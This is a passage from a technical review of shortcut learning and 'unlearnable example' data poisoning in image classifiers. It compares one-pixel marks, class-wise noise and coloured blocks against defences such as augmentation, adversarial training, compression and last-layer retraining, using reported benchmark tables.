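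Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, went down to a single marked image. They added a pattern v to a few training images of one class c and measured how often the same pattern raised the predicted probability of that class on test images. For datasets with ten classes, their score is

Pr[f_c(x + v) − f_c(x) > 0.1]

where f_c is the probability the network gives to class c. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), each with at least 50,000 training images. With their strongest pattern, random noise over the whole image, one to three marked images were enough to raise the score significantly. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed. Noise spread over the image generally had a stronger effect than a small shape in one place.

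This seems to contradict Huang's finding that random and error-minimising noise became effective triggers only when most training images carried them. But Yang's strongest pattern can change a pixel value by the full range, about 32 times Huang's limit, and the score counts any rise of more than ten percentage points, even if the predicted class stays the same. A strong pattern on three images can make a weak trigger, but ruining accuracy on a class requires marking almost all of its images.

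### Patches that vary within a class

Malhotra and Bowers also considered the possibility that networks prefer these marks to shapes only because the marks never change. They therefore drew a new mark for every image from a distribution that depended on the class:

- The single pixel varied in position and colour around an average for the class.
- In the greyscale images with black and white specks, each pixel became a speck at random, with a probability between 3% and 6% depending on the class.
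- The added noise covered a range of eight brightness steps, and the centre of that range lay between −50 and +50 depending on the class.

This made little difference to the single-pixel results. VGG-16 behaved almost as before, and ResNet-101 did somewhat better on images without the pixel but still lost most of its accuracy. With the specks, accuracy on swapped marks rose from zero to chance, so there was still no sign that the networks recognised the objects.

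It may seem surprising that randomly placed specks can identify a class, but their number is very regular. At a probability of 3%, about 1,505 of the 50,176 pixels in an image become specks, with a standard deviation of

√(50,176 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 38

If the ten classes were evenly spaced between 3% and 6%, neighbouring classes would differ by about 167 specks, or at least three standard deviations. A network could then tell the classes apart quite well by estimating how speckled an image is, wherever the specks are.

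The same calculation for images of 32 by 32 pixels gives about 31 specks at 3%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 and a difference of only 3.4 between neighbouring classes, so the classes overlap heavily. Malhotra and colleagues found that this noise was a much weaker cue at the smaller size, and that the networks relied on it again once the researchers strengthened it. The amount of variation in a patch therefore matters less than whether it blurs the differences between classes.

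In the removal tests, networks trained with added noise lost more accuracy when the noise was taken away than when it was swapped, probably because they had come to depend on some noise being there. The noise brightens or darkens the whole photograph by up to 50 steps and adds a fine grain. Photographs already differ in brightness, so the noise is a less clear cue than a fixed pattern, which may have led the networks to learn something about the objects as well. That would explain why they kept some accuracy when the brightness shift was wrong.

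For the one-pixel shortcut, Wu and colleagues separated position from colour. They trained a ResNet-18 on four versions of CIFAR-10, and clean test accuracy depended strongly on what stayed fixed within a class:

| Position within a class | Colour within a class | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, found by search | Fixed, found by search | 15.6 |
| Fixed, found by search | Random | 46.2 |
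| Fixed, chosen at random | Fixed, chosen at random | 50.7 on average |
| Varies | Fixed | 85.3 |

A fixed colour is nearly useless if the pixel can be anywhere. Many photographs already contain black or white pixels, so one more doesn't identify the class. A fixed position is much more useful, even when the colour is random, because the network can learn to detect when the pixel at that spot stands out from its neighbours.

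The 50.7% is an average over ten random choices, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so some pixels work far better than others. Malhotra and Bowers also chose their pixels at random, yet their networks relied on them completely. The difference may be partly because Wu's training included random crops and flips, which move the pixel.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and multilayer perceptrons

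Most of these results come from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, called tokens, and repeatedly combines information from all of them. In a multilayer perceptron, each unit in the first layer receives every pixel value, so nothing in the design specifies which pixels are neighbours.

Wu and colleagues compared four convolutional networks with two small transformers, CVT and CCT, on CIFAR-10.

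| Network | Type | Unmarked (%) | One pixel (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Convolutional | 70.3 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 94.0 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 94.1 | 11.5 | 23.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Convolutional | 96.1 | 12.8 | 24.0 |
| CVT-7-4 | Transformer | 87.5 | 18.2 | 27.6 |
| CCT-7-3×1 | Transformer | 89.0 | 18.0 | 27.1 |

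All six networks fail on clean images, and the small differences between them are weak evidence of which type is safer. The noise lowers accuracy most on ResNet-18, the network that Wu's team used to make it. The pixel isn't made with a network, so it has no such advantage against any one design.

Size doesn't protect a network either. Wu's team trained six WideResNets that differed only in width, from 0.37 million to 145.8 million parameters, on images with a one-pixel patch. Their clean test accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 21.8%, with no trend with width. The smallest network got 21.2% and the largest got 18.0%.

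Class-wise noise also transfers well between convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues generated theirs with a ResNet-18, and it lowered the accuracy of VGG-11, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 to between 13.5% and 16.9%. With their sample-wise noise, VGG-11 reached 29.0%, compared with 19.9% for ResNet-18. VGG-11 also reached 28.3% with Yu's synthetic perturbations, while the other three networks reached between 10.6% and 14.9%.

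Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, did find a ranking. They pasted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into every training image, in a different place for each class, and trained all three types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They measured reliance on the square as

D = accuracy on marked test images − accuracy on clean test images

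On all four datasets, D was largest for the transformers and smallest for the convolutional networks, with the multilayer perceptrons in between.

This ranking may partly reflect how well each type of network learns unmarked pictures. Accuracy on marked images was nearly perfect for all of them, so D is roughly 100% minus accuracy on clean images. If a multilayer perceptron can't get more than 57% on clean CIFAR-10 images however it is trained, its D would be at least 43 points even if the square hadn't hindered its learning at all. Comparing each network with a copy trained on unmarked images would remove this problem.

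The choice of shortcut also matters. All classes have the same white square, so only its location identifies the class. A transformer normally receives a positional encoding, an explicit code for each token's position, which makes location easy to learn. A convolutional network's filters respond the same way everywhere, so it has to get the location indirectly, for example from the edges of the image.

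Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) tested this in a later version of *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* by removing the positional encodings from transformers. According to their results section, these transformers did much better, almost as well as convolutional networks, but according to their abstract, they ignored the pictures most. The results section is more plausible because a transformer without positional encodings treats the tokens as an unordered set and has little information about where the white square is.

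They also found that D increased with the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. They suggest that fast training favours cues that are easy to learn. If so, comparisons between network types also depend on how carefully the experimenters chose the learning rate for each type.

The gap between network types nearly disappears when the cue doesn't depend on location. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), small networks had to identify which of four shapes an image showed, and in training the texture usually matched the shape. When texture and shape didn't match in testing, a convolutional network chose the correct shape 5.6% of the time and a transformer 3.8%.

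Changing the design within one type of network may still help. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) tests a transformer that selects which tokens to process, inspired by the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. After training on photographs with a different tint for each of 100 classes, it did better on untinted photographs than a standard transformer, especially when it could process more of the image.

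### Fixed filters in the first layer

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers tried to prevent the shortcut by restricting what the network can detect. They replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 filters that training couldn't change. These were Gabor filters, a standard model of cells in the early visual cortex that respond to edges and bars. Each filter is a striped pattern that fades out from its centre:

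g(x, y) = exp(−(x'² + γ²y'²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx'/λ + φ)

Here x' and y' are the coordinates after rotating the filter, λ is the width of one pair of light and dark stripes, φ shifts the stripes, γ sets how elongated the filter is, and σ sets how far it extends. Eight orientations, four shifts and two degrees of elongation give the 64 filters. All filters in a network had the same λ, which the experimenters varied from 3 to 8 pixels.

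A filter like this responds weakly to a single pixel. With λ = 5 and the middle of the three bandwidths they tested, σ is about 2 pixels. If the filter is round, stripes that match its pattern produce a response about 14 times as strong as one pixel of the same contrast does.

With λ at 4 or 5 and above, the network was about equally accurate with the right pixel, a wrong pixel or no pixel. The specks had no visible effect either, but this is weaker evidence because the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size the specks are a poor cue for ordinary networks too. The added noise still affected accuracy, though the network stayed well above chance in all tests.

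Accuracy on unmarked CIFAR-10 was only about 70%, compared with about 95% for a standard network. Malhotra and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the missing colour and to using a single stripe width at a time. They argue that the rest shows how much ordinary networks depend on fine detail that people ignore.

They also point out that the filters don't make a network prefer shapes, so it would still rely on any mark large enough to pass through them. Blocks of different brightness, for example, have long edges of the kind that Gabor filters detect.

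### Would people learn the patch?

People don't seem to classify photographs by a stray pixel, but many of these marks are nearly invisible, so comparing people with networks on them is unfair. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) used a cue that was easy to see. Its figures were made of 30 to 55 coloured tiles arranged in five bars. They belonged to five categories, and the arrangement of the bars gave each category its own shape. In one experiment, each category also had a tile of a particular colour in a particular place.

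Twenty-five people learned the categories from 300 examples, each shown for one second and followed by the right answer. In tests with new figures, they classified about 70% correctly when both cues were present. When the bars were scattered and only the tile identified the category, they scored at chance (20%). A ResNet-50, by contrast, relied more on the tile than on the shape.

The experimenters then removed the shape from a fifth of the training figures, so that only the tile was always reliable. The network relied almost entirely on the tile, while another 25 people still ignored it. Malhotra and colleagues found the same difference between the network and people when the cue was the colour of one bar or the average size of the tiles. A network previously trained to favour shape also switched to the more reliable cue.

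A preference for shape can't be the whole explanation, because people failed even when there was no shape to learn. In another experiment, the bars were always scattered, and different groups of ten people had to learn different cues. The network learned all the cues.

| Only reliable cue | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7 |
| Average size of the tiles | 52.4 |
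| Colour of one bar | 21.5 |
| Position and colour of one tile | 17.5 |

Telling people which cue to use, showing them examples, giving them three seconds per figure and paying them more made no significant difference. People in a pilot study could remember where a tile was and point to it accurately, so the tiles were easy enough to see. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is memory, because a person has to compare many colours and places across many figures to learn which tile matters.

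The network had important advantages over people, since it went through 2,000 figures repeatedly until it had learned them, while people saw a few hundred figures once. But the experimenters also built a statistical model with no preference for shape, and it learned the tile from the same kind of sequence that people saw, so the examples contained enough information. With much more practice, or with pen and paper, people might well find the tile, but that would be closer to solving a puzzle than to recognising an object.

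People did use a shortcut when it covered the whole figure. When overall colour and shape were equally reliable, 13 of 25 people relied mainly on colour, and when colour was more reliable, 18 of 25 did.

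## Does data augmentation or adversarial training break the shortcut?

Data augmentation and adversarial training can each break the shortcut, depending on how widely the patch is spread over the image and how much it changes each pixel. A patch works best when it looks the same on every image of its class, but most training procedures use data augmentation, which alters the images each time the network processes them to stop it from memorising them. Adversarial training alters each image in the way that most raises the loss.

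### Random crops and flips

The synthetic perturbations in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* withstand random crops and flips only because they repeat each value over a block of 8 by 8 pixels. When Yu and colleagues used a separate value for every pixel, networks kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They suggest that blocks survive because neighbouring pixels are alike, as in natural images.

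A more specific explanation is the size of the shifts. The usual crop for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border and cuts out a random 32 by 32 window. This moves the picture by up to four pixels horizontally and up to four vertically, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 equally likely positions. We can measure how much of a random pattern survives a shift by its correlation with the shifted copy, where 1 means the patterns are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

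After a horizontal shift of s pixels, a share 1 − |s|/8 of the pixels still has the value of its old block. The average size of a shift is (0 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)) / 9 = 20/9, or about 2.2 pixels, so the average correlation is

horizontal shifts only: 1 − 2.2/8 ≈ 0.72

shifts in both directions: 0.72² ≈ 0.52

When shifted, a block pattern keeps about half its correlation with itself on average. If every pixel has an independent value, a shift of even one pixel lines up unrelated values. Only the unshifted position out of 81 still matches, so the average correlation is about 0.01.

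Flips affect block and per-pixel patterns equally, because the mirror image of a random pattern is unrelated to the original. With flips, a class has either two block patterns that each shift slightly or 162 unrelated per-pixel patterns. A weighted sum of pixel values can't match 162 unrelated patterns well.

A convolutional network can learn class-wise per-pixel noise despite the shifts, because its filters can detect the same local detail anywhere in the image. This is probably what happened in the experiments where accuracy peaked at 66.6% and then fell to 11.6%. But networks don't always learn the noise. Zhu and colleagues trained several with crops and flips, and the results for per-pixel noise varied widely, while coloured blocks worked every time.

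| Network and dataset | Class-wise per-pixel noise (%) | Regions-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.0 | 13.9 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 23.6 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 55.7 | 21.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 53.6 | 4.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Yu's per-pixel noise also varies between images of the same class, which may have made it harder to learn than noise that is the same across the class.

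### Cutout, Mixup and RandAugment

Cutout, an augmentation method, blanks a randomly placed square in each training image, normally 16 by 16 pixels for CIFAR-10. It hides a pixel near the middle of the image a quarter of the time, and one in a corner about 6% of the time. If the mark were a single pixel in the middle, the network would process each image without it about 50 times over 200 passes through the data. This resembles leaving some images of every class unmarked, because the network can reduce its errors on those versions only by learning about the picture.

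Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions:

x = λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b, y = λy_a + (1 − λ)y_b

Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so it blends their patches too. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the cat patch at 70% strength and the dog patch at 30%. The patches still determine the mixed label, but the network has to measure their strength instead of only detecting them. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area. If the patch is a single pixel, the network can't use it to work out the size of the rectangle, and so can't get the label proportions from it.

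RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen changes, such as rotating or shearing the image or altering its contrast or colour. Rotating an image by a few degrees moves a single pixel and smears it over its neighbours.

Wu and colleagues tested most of these treatments on a ResNet-18, with training images that contained the one-pixel shortcut, error-minimising noise or both. Standard training included crops and flips.

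| Training | Unmarked (%) | One pixel (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) | Both marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0 | 15.6 | 19.6 | 16.7 |
| Mixup | 94.8 | 33.1 | 38.2 | 23.2 |
| Cutout | 94.8 | 61.7 | 25.8 | 24.4 |
| RandAugment | 94.9 | 71.2 | 51.7 | 39.6 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.9 | 79.7 | 36.3 | 33.9 |
| Adversarial | 82.7 | 11.1 | 83.0 | 10.6 |
| Adversarial and Mixup | 87.9 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 13.8 |
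| Adversarial and Cutout | 84.6 | 24.6 | 84.2 | 23.8 |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.5 | 44.9 | 85.1 | 46.2 |

Cutout raised accuracy by 46 percentage points for the pixel but only six for the noise. Wu's team attributes this difference to where the marks are. Cutout can hide the whole pixel, but the noise covers the entire image, so three quarters of it remains. Adding Cutout to RandAugment lowered accuracy for the noise from 51.7% to 36.3%. A blanked square can hide an animal's head but leave most of the noise, which may make the noise a more dependable cue than the animal.

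Adding pixels makes the local mark harder for augmentation to break. As the number of pixels per class rose from one to four, accuracy under Cutout fell from 61.7% to 40.0%, 25.4% and then 20.2%. Under RandAugment it fell from 71.2% to 46.5%, 34.7% and then 33.5%. Two pixels were enough to bring accuracy under Mixup down to 10%. If the pixels are far apart, the single square that Cutout blanks rarely hides them all. The extra pixels also make the mark easier for people to see.

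The bright pixels that Evtimov and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they change about 22 values scattered over the image. The team trained with smaller crops, flips, shifts, rotations of up to 30 degrees, large changes in brightness and slight changes in contrast, but the best clean accuracy stayed about the same. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 made no difference either, as one might expect for pixels at maximum brightness.

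With the strong augmentation, squares that changed brightness by 10% no longer stopped networks from learning to classify clean images. Evtimov's team recommends changing the brightness by 30% instead, which makes the squares more visible.

Results for the same treatment vary considerably between laboratories. With Mixup, error-minimising noise left 38.2% accuracy in Wu's experiment and 57.4% in Yu's. Yu's block perturbations lowered accuracy more than error-minimising noise under all four treatments that Yu and colleagues tried:

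| Treatment | Block perturbations (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 10.6 | 18.9 |
| CutMix | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 24.4 | 41.6 |
| Mixup | 39.5 | 57.4 |

Fast AutoAugment uses combinations of image changes found by an automatic search. None of the four treatments restored anything close to normal accuracy.

### Why adversarial training removes noise but not a pixel

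Adversarial training solves a problem with two parts:

min over Θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ: L(F_Θ(x'ᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

For each marked image x', the inner part of adversarial training searches for the change δ that raises the loss most within a training budget ρ. The outer part trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Wu's team used a budget of 8/255 and searched for each change in ten steps.

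If error-minimising noise has raised a pixel value from 100 to 108, the inner search can lower it by eight and restore the original. It can do the same everywhere in the image, so a network that relies on the noise gets a high loss and has to learn something else. But if the one-pixel shortcut has replaced a sky pixel of value 150 with a black pixel of value 0, the search can raise it only to 8, which is still nearly black.

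This explains why, in Wu's results, adversarial training raised accuracy from 19.6% to 83.0% with the noise but lowered it from 15.6% to 11.1% with the pixel. The search can still disturb faint details of the animals, so adversarial training probably makes the network rely more on the pixel by making the picture harder to use.

Adversarial training on the marked images gave 83.0% accuracy, about the same as the 82.7% from adversarial training on unmarked images. The noise therefore did no further harm, but accuracy was still 11 points lower than with ordinary training on unmarked images.

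Wu's team also measured the training budget by length, which lets the search spend its whole budget on one pixel.

| Length budget | Unmarked (%) | One pixel (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.7 | 43.3 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 82.6 | 50.3 | 81.8 |
| 2 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.5 |

Changing one pixel from black to white moves the image an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. A budget of 2 is therefore enough to restore any single pixel, and at that budget the mark no longer lowers accuracy. Noise limited to 8/255 moves the image at most 1.74, yet a budget of 1 almost cancels its effect. A pixel can still stand out from its neighbours after losing half its contrast, but faint noise at half strength is probably much harder to separate from the picture.

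Putting both marks on the same images combines their strengths. The highest accuracy any treatment reached in Wu's experiment was 46.2%, with adversarial training and RandAugment used together. That is still well above guessing, so combining the marks makes the treatments less effective but not useless.

### How large the training budget has to be

A training budget at least as large as the mark comes with a guarantee, which Tao and colleagues proved in 2021. If the mark d changes no value by more than ρ, the clean image x = x' − d is one of the images that the inner search can reach. It follows that

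L(F(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ: L(F(x' + δ), y)

The loss on the clean image can't exceed the worst loss near the marked one. A network that gets a low loss in adversarial training must therefore also do well on the clean versions of its training images, but training may not reach a low loss.

In practice, a smaller budget can be enough. Zhu and colleagues added marks of strength 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 with different budgets, without crops or flips. The last column gives the results for robust error-minimising noise.

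| Training budget | 16 coloured blocks (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) | Robust noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 10.1 | 25.3 |
| 2/255 | 29.6 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| 3/255 | 50.1 | 18.6 | 33.7 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 46.0 |
| 6/255 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| 8/255 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| 16/255 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 |

Accuracy is highest at a training budget of 6/255, slightly below the strength of the mark. At larger budgets, accuracy falls because the altered images become harder to learn from. The robust noise still works at slightly larger training budgets than the others do, but it fails before the budget matches its strength. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* similarly reports that earlier robust methods work only when the training budget is less than half the perturbation budget.

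Zhu's team proved two conditions under which a patch can survive adversarial training. One is that the patch's strength exceeds the training budget by a large enough margin. Suppose a patch has random values of +ε and −ε, and a linear classifier that uses the patch's own patterns as weights can separate the images by class. Raising the patch's strength to ε + η keeps the images separable during training with a budget of η, because the inner search can at most undo the increase. On CIFAR-10, a strength of 8/255 is nearly enough for this kind of separation. Zhu's team uses this to explain why training with a budget of 8/255 failed against noise of 16/255 in earlier experiments.

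The gap doesn't predict the results in the table well. With 16 coloured blocks and a training budget of 4/255, the remaining gap is 4/255, and a linear model can still fit 98.3% of images marked at that strength. Yet the ResNet-18 reached 72.1% on clean images, so it must have learned much from the pictures. Apparently, a cue can be easy for a linear model to detect but too weak to stop a deep network from learning the object.

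The other condition is about the ratio of the two budgets. For a training budget ε, a class-wise patch of strength at most 4ε can keep the images linearly separable if

e^(−dε²/8) + e^(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

The theorem doesn't apply to the experiment that Zhu's team considers a confirmation of it, in which a training budget of 2/255 failed against 8/255 marks. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 values per image, N = 50,000 images and C = 10 classes, the theorem's condition holds only when ε is at least about 48/255. The patch could then need a strength of up to 193/255, which is clearly visible. At 2/255, the condition fails because its left side is about 0.98 and its right side is one millionth.

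### Compression, greyscale and strong augmentation

Adversarial training is slow because it searches for a new change to every image at every training step. Simple image processing takes much less computation. Image Shortcut Squeezing (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) uses greyscale conversion, JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, according to *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026).

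Each of these operations weakens a different kind of cue. Greyscale conversion acts on patterns that depend on colour. If a block has eight steps more red and blue but eight steps less green, the usual conversion makes it only about 1.4 steps darker. JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail. Reducing colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With two bits per colour, the four levels are 85 steps apart, so a change of eight steps moves only about one value in ten to another level.

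In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Image Shortcut Squeezing restored accuracy to 85.2% against error-minimising noise but only to 67.1% against 16 coloured blocks. Large uniform blocks contain little fine detail for compression to remove. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that how well such processing works depends greatly on the kind of perturbation.

Zhu's team developed a defence that joins strong augmentation with noise from a simple network:

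1. Train a two-layer network on the suspect images, using adversarial training.
2. For each image, find a small change that raises this network's loss, and add it to the image.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the altered images with random resized crops, flips, colour changes and occasional greyscale conversion.

The two-layer network can detect the patch but can't learn much about the objects, so changes that make it misclassify images should mainly disrupt the patch. The computationally heavy search for these changes involves only this small network. The procedure took about 80 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 270 for ordinary adversarial training.

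| Treatment | 16 coloured blocks (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond crops and flips | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| Noise from the simple network | 56.4 | 10.7 |
| Strong augmentation | 77.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Best form of adversarial training | 85.8 | 84.0 |

On error-minimising noise, the simple network's changes had almost no effect alone but added 12 points to strong augmentation. Augmentation may weaken the mark enough for the remaining changes to matter. The combination also worked on CIFAR-100, reaching 72.9% on the blocks and 71.6% on the noise, compared with about 53% and 52% for adversarial training.

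As Zhu's team increased the colour changes and greyscale conversion from a fifth of full strength to full, without any noise from the simple network, accuracy with coloured blocks rose steadily from 47.0% to 77.2%. With error-minimising noise, it rose from 44.7% to 75.6%. The same patch can therefore look effective or useless depending on the augmentation settings.

### The contest in 2026

People who add the marks and people who try to defeat them both now use automatic searches. Dang and colleagues first train a ResNet-18 on marked images until it relies on the mark. They then search up to 18 operations, including shearing, blur and greyscale conversion, for combinations that raise this network's loss without changing the image too much. They begin training the final network on whichever of several random versions of each image has the highest loss.

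Against error-minimising noise, Dang's team reached 80.0% accuracy on clean images by training on the hardest version of each image, made with learned combinations of operations. Choosing the operations at random instead gave 77.3%. Choosing the hardest version matters more than learning the combinations, since accuracy stayed near 25% when the team used the learned combinations in standard training without that choice.

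In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to make marks that survive low-pass filtering, which keeps an image's broad changes in brightness and removes fine detail. They found that existing marks become much less effective after this filtering and concluded that those marks work mainly through fine detail.

FUSE ("Full-spectrum Unlearnable Examples") trains a small network to generate marks with a strength of up to 8/255. At each step, it removes a random band of frequencies from the marked image and adjusts the generator so that the remaining bands still produce a low classification loss. It also rewards marks whose energy is spread over many frequencies and links the predictions from broad and fine detail. Cai's team calls the method class-wise, but the generator takes each image as input, so marks can differ within a class.

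The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The low-pass filter removes horizontal and vertical frequencies above half the maximum.

| Treatment | Unmarked (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) | Yu's block perturbations (%) | One pixel (%) | FUSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 95.1 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| CutMix | 95.5 | 26.2 | 20.9 | 76.4 | 13.1 |
| Mixup | 95.0 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 14.4 |
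| Low-pass filter | 90.4 | 23.6 | 54.2 | – | 10.1 |
| Adversarial training | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Zhu's combined defence | 92.8 | 88.0 | 64.3 | 78.8 | 25.1 |

FUSE gives the lowest accuracy in every row. Several of the comparison figures appear to come from earlier papers, since the one-pixel results for Cutout, Mixup and adversarial training match Wu's to a hundredth of a point. The table therefore does not test all methods under identical conditions.

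Low-pass filtering raised accuracy with Yu's blocks from 13.5% to 54.2%. This is surprising because, by a rough calculation, about nine tenths of the energy of a random pattern of 8 by 8 blocks lies below the filter's cutoff. The network may have relied mainly on the sharp edges between blocks, which the filter blurs. Error-minimising noise, which looks finer, kept much more of its effect after filtering.

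FUSE resists low-pass filtering much less without random removal of bands, and accuracy after filtering rises from 10.1% to 57.4%. Heavy compression still weakens the marks considerably. When Cai's team combined low-pass filtering with JPEG compression, accuracy rose from 11.0% at a JPEG quality of 90 to 25.4% at 50 and 54.6% at 10, where unmarked images gave 82.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, accuracy with FUSE never exceeded 9.5% at any quality, while unmarked images gave at least 54.6%.

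The 10.8% under adversarial training is the most striking result, because FUSE's marks are no stronger than those that adversarial training usually defeats. If the training budget was at least 8/255, Tao's guarantee means that a network with a low adversarial loss on the marked images cannot fail on their clean versions. So either the budget was smaller, or training never reached a low loss. The network's training loss under attack would show which. If it stayed high, FUSE makes adversarial training fail rather than giving the network a shortcut that survives it.

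## What is left in the network when the patch is removed?

Augmentation and adversarial training disturb a patch while the network trains. The patch can also be removed completely, from either the test images or the training images. Removing it from the test images doesn't change the trained network, and the removal tests showed that accuracy is then low. If it is removed from the training images, a new network has to be trained on the cleaned data.

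Low accuracy after the patch is removed doesn't show whether the network never learned to recognise the pictures, or learned something about them but still relied on the patch to predict labels. The difference matters to people who mark their photographs to protect them, because a network that makes useless predictions could still contain information about the photographs.

### Training a new last layer

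The convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 turn an image x into 512 numbers, called features. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class:

s = V h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the list of features, V contains the weights, b contains one constant per class, and s contains the class scores. A network might have features that respond to wings or fur but give them almost no weight in V. To find out, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). This method freezes the layers that compute h(x), discards V and b, and fits new ones on images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the class. The new layer can only use information that the frozen layers already provide.

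Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied the method to marked versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 60 epochs and saved a checkpoint of the network after every epoch. For each checkpoint, they trained a new last layer on 5,000 random clean images and measured its accuracy on clean test images. They did the same for an untrained network with random parameters, which reached 36.0%. Random filters preserve a good deal of information about an image, so features have to beat 36.0%, rather than the 10% expected from guessing, to show that the network learned anything useful from the marked data.

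The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint for four types of network.

| Training images | ResNet-18 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 36.0 | 35.7 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.8 | 72.1 | 62.2 | 55.6 |
| Regions-4 | 48.1 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| One pixel | 47.7 | 39.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 34.1 | 30.5 | 36.3 | 44.9 |

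With random noise, every network learned much better features than random parameters provide, but with error-minimising noise, the three convolutional networks learned worse ones. The results also depend on the dataset. A ResNet-18 trained with class-wise random noise reached 47.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.1% for random parameters, but only 27.4% on the house numbers in SVHN, where random parameters reached 32.1%.

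Training can therefore remove information about the picture that was present in the network when its parameters were random. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found the same effect without added patches. They trained networks on images in which an object's colour and shape each identified its class. Afterwards, a linear classifier could predict the colour from the networks' features almost perfectly, but in some layers of one network it predicted the shape less accurately than before training.

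Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that even the networks trained on error-minimising noise learned something useful, because their loss on clean test images was lower than with random features (2.04 compared with 2.38 for ResNet-18). This comparison is weak evidence of useful features because the classifier with random features must have been overconfident. Its loss was higher than the 2.30 (ln 10) that a classifier would get by ignoring the image and giving every class a probability of 10%.

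Deep feature reweighting is also a poor way to get a working classifier. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on partly marked data, a ResNet-18 trained only on 5,000 unmarked images reached 82.6%, well above every figure in the table. Someone with that many unmarked images would do better to train on them alone.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura later concluded from the swap test that networks learn the perturbation "as opposed to any useful features from data", but the results for Regions-4 and the single pixel conflict with that conclusion. The swap test shows that the predictions follow the patch, but it can't show what else the features contain.

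### Useful features appear early and then disappear

Each figure in the table is the highest of 60 test accuracies, one per epoch. Choosing the best checkpoint this way inflates the result slightly, but with 10,000 test images the random error is only about half a percentage point, far too little to explain a gain of 12 points. More importantly, the table shows only that the network had useful features at some point during training, and it may have lost them by the end.

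For class-wise random noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that useful features appeared only in the first epochs and that further training overwrote them. They describe the features from one-pixel training as no better than random, but the best checkpoint reached 47.7%, so that advantage was presumably also brief. They published no curve over the course of training for Regions-4. A developer who trains to the end, as is usual, may end up with none of the useful features, but one with clean images can test the checkpoints and keep the best.

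The overwriting helps explain why accuracy on clean images rises and then collapses during training on random noise. A new last layer didn't restore the accuracy, so the features themselves must have changed, not just the last layer's use of them. Earlier layers might still contain information about the picture, but this method doesn't test for that.

We can also estimate how much the network learned but did not use by comparing these results with the peak accuracies from *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*.

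| Training images | Peak with original last layer (%) | Best with new last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 33.2 | 34.1 |
| Regions-4 | 24.5 | 48.1 |

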